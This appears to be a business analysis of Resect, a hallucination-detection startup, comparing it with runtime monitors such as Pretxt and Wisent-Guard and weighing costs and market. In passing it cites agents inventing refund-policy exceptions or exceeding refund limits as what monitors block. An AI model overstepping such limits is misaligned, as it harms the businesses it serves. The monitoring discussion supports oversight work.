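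Pretxt supervises agents while they work. Its software compares each action with the customer's rules and steps in before the agent breaks one, for example by inventing an exception to a refund policy. Wheatley (2026), in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, reports that the founders rejected the common practice of using a second language model as a judge because it is slow and expensive and involves guesswork. Pretxt's "near-deterministic" engine takes milliseconds, and the company says it can be up to 60 times faster. Since it evaluates actions, it shouldn't need a model's activations and could work with closed models. It could stop an agent from refunding $5,000 when the limit is $500, but it couldn't use a rule to establish that the composer died in 1888.

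Wisent-Guard, a package that developers can run on their own machines, is the free alternative closest to Resect's product. A developer supplies pairs of good and bad examples, and the package trains classifiers on the model's activations. It monitors the model during generation, can stop an answer early and replace it with a preset message, and logs responses. The MIT license allows commercial use. SourcePulse's *wisent-guard* reports a 43% reduction in hallucinations for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

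To judge the 43% figure, readers also need to know the share of true answers that the package blocked, because a guard that stopped 43% of all answers at random would also stop 43% of the false ones. According to the directory, the package is experimental and users have to tune the choice of layers and tokens for each use. A hospital would probably want a supplier to do that tuning and provide support when something breaks.

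### What is different about Resect

Resect's individual functions are not new. Goodfire and Wisent-Guard both read activations, and both can act while a model is running. Resect's surgical language is also familiar, since Goodfire was comparing its tools to brain surgery in 2024. In SiliconANGLE, Walton says many people think the internals of language models are out of reach, and he disagrees. Goodfire's investors evidently disagreed too, well before Resect launched.

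Resect's combination of features is more distinctive. The company says a single system will catch a hallucination before it occurs, correct it and produce an audit trail for compliance staff, using a model that someone else built. Goodfire sells mainly to people who develop models, while Resect wants to sell to the people responsible for a model's output. CTGT may be closest to Resect in this respect. On the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, it pitches to regulated companies in fields such as healthcare and finance that struggle with hallucinations, and promises to cut their computing costs by a factor of ten.

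If Resect's product works as described, its combination of a detector, a correction system and a tamper-evident log could be worth paying for, even though the parts are available elsewhere. Most compliance departments can't assemble them from research code. But a well-funded competitor could copy the combination fairly quickly, unless Resect's detector is much better than the published ones or its patent is broad.

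### Who would buy it

In Resect's five target industries, the in-stream tools suit only organizations that run an open-weight model themselves or can persuade their hosting company to install the tools. Many more organizations in those industries worry about hallucinations.

Hospitals and banks are the most natural customers because they have a reason to keep patient or client data on their own machines and they employ people to manage risk. Some may refuse to use DeepSeek or Qwen because the developers are Chinese, which would leave only Llama of the three model families Resect has named. Research organizations often have the technical skill to run open-weight models, but that skill also makes them the most likely to use free tools.

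Publishers might run a model on their own archives, where Veritas could compare each answer with the source article. The in-stream tools would matter more when a writer asks about something outside the archive. Schools mostly buy finished software and would have little use for a tool that attaches to a model's layers, so Resect's customer in education would probably be a software company. Selling to software companies and model hosts could suit Resect in general, since one contract would reach many users.

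Customers would also have to decide whether checking the flagged claims is worth an editor's time. Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and checking each claim costs $5. With the best published probe for long answers, at a 10% false positive rate, the editor would check 112 flagged claims for $560 and find 14 errors.

| What the editor checks | Cost | Errors found | Cost per error found |
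|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | $560 | 14 | $40 |
| All 1,000 claims | $5,000 | 20 | $250 |
| The 888 unflagged claims as well | $4,440 extra | 6 more | $740 |

If an undetected error costs the company less than $40 on average, checking isn't worthwhile even with the detector. If it costs more than $740, the company should check everything, and the detector saves it very little. The detector is most useful between those figures, before counting Resect's fee, which is awkward for Resect because it targets industries where a wrong fact can be very expensive. In live chat, though, an editor can't check an answer before the customer reads it, so the choice is between an imperfect automatic tool and none.

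### What fabricated references cost Deloitte

In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) that Australia's government had paid it for a report on the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government published the report. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

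The refund was probably the smaller part of the damage, because the firm sells careful analysis and newspapers around the world covered the story. Resect can point to this kind of loss when it talks to customers in research and finance.

But Resect's in-stream tools couldn't have prevented it, because OpenAI's model is closed. For citations, at least, the cheapest remedy is to check the finished text. An ordinary search for each reference would probably have shown which papers didn't exist. At the 3.5 cents per check that Prasad and colleagues estimated for a model with web search, checking 200 references would cost $7.

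### The case for the business

There seems to be demand. A McKinsey survey that Goodfire cited at its launch found that 44% of business leaders had seen negative consequences from unintended model behavior. That figure covers much more than hallucination, and Goodfire had an interest in citing it. But companies have since kept paying for ways to monitor AI, and LangSmith's 7,000 organizations are the clearest sign of this.

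Regulated buyers also want evidence from someone other than the model's maker. A bank can't easily check a developer's claim that its model rarely guesses, but it could test an independent detector on its own documents and show the results to an auditor. Building a detector in-house is hard, even though the mathematics is simple, because the bank would need staff who understand activations, thousands of labeled examples from its own field, and a newly trained probe whenever it changed models.

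Goodfire charges enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month for Silico, and projects staffed by its own engineers can easily reach seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. At Silico's price of $12,000 per user per year, Resect would need about 1,040 users to cover the $12.5 million payroll. Around a dozen million-dollar projects would also cover it. Neither target is absurd for a company selling to banks, but Resect would have to reach one of them within about two years or raise more money.

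Open-source software could help Resect find those customers. Asymptote Labs gives away a tool that records what AI agents do, and a Wall Street trading firm discovered the company while testing the tool on its own machines, as AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026) reports. Engineers at a bank can try free software without a purchasing process, and some of them will later ask for the paid version. Resect plans the same approach, but it needs to publish working code first.

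### The case against it

Resect's biggest commercial problem is that many companies use closed models, which its in-stream tools can't access without the model makers' help. OpenAI has been talking to Goodfire, and any model maker that buys such a company will probably choose one with a longer research record than Resect's.

Model makers can also reduce the problem themselves. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a low guessing rate. Other leading models still guess often, so the market remains for now, but a customer's next model upgrade could make Resect's product much less valuable.

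Free alternatives limit what Resect can charge. Wisent-Guard is unpolished, but a linear probe is a small program, and AI coding agents make it much easier for a bank's own engineers to build and maintain one. Resect would need to charge for things that are harder to reproduce, such as labeled medical and financial data, tested thresholds for each model, and a supplier who accepts some responsibility when the tool fails. A contract that paid customers for missed hallucinations would set Resect apart from every free package, but the company could only afford to offer one if its detector were much better than published ones.
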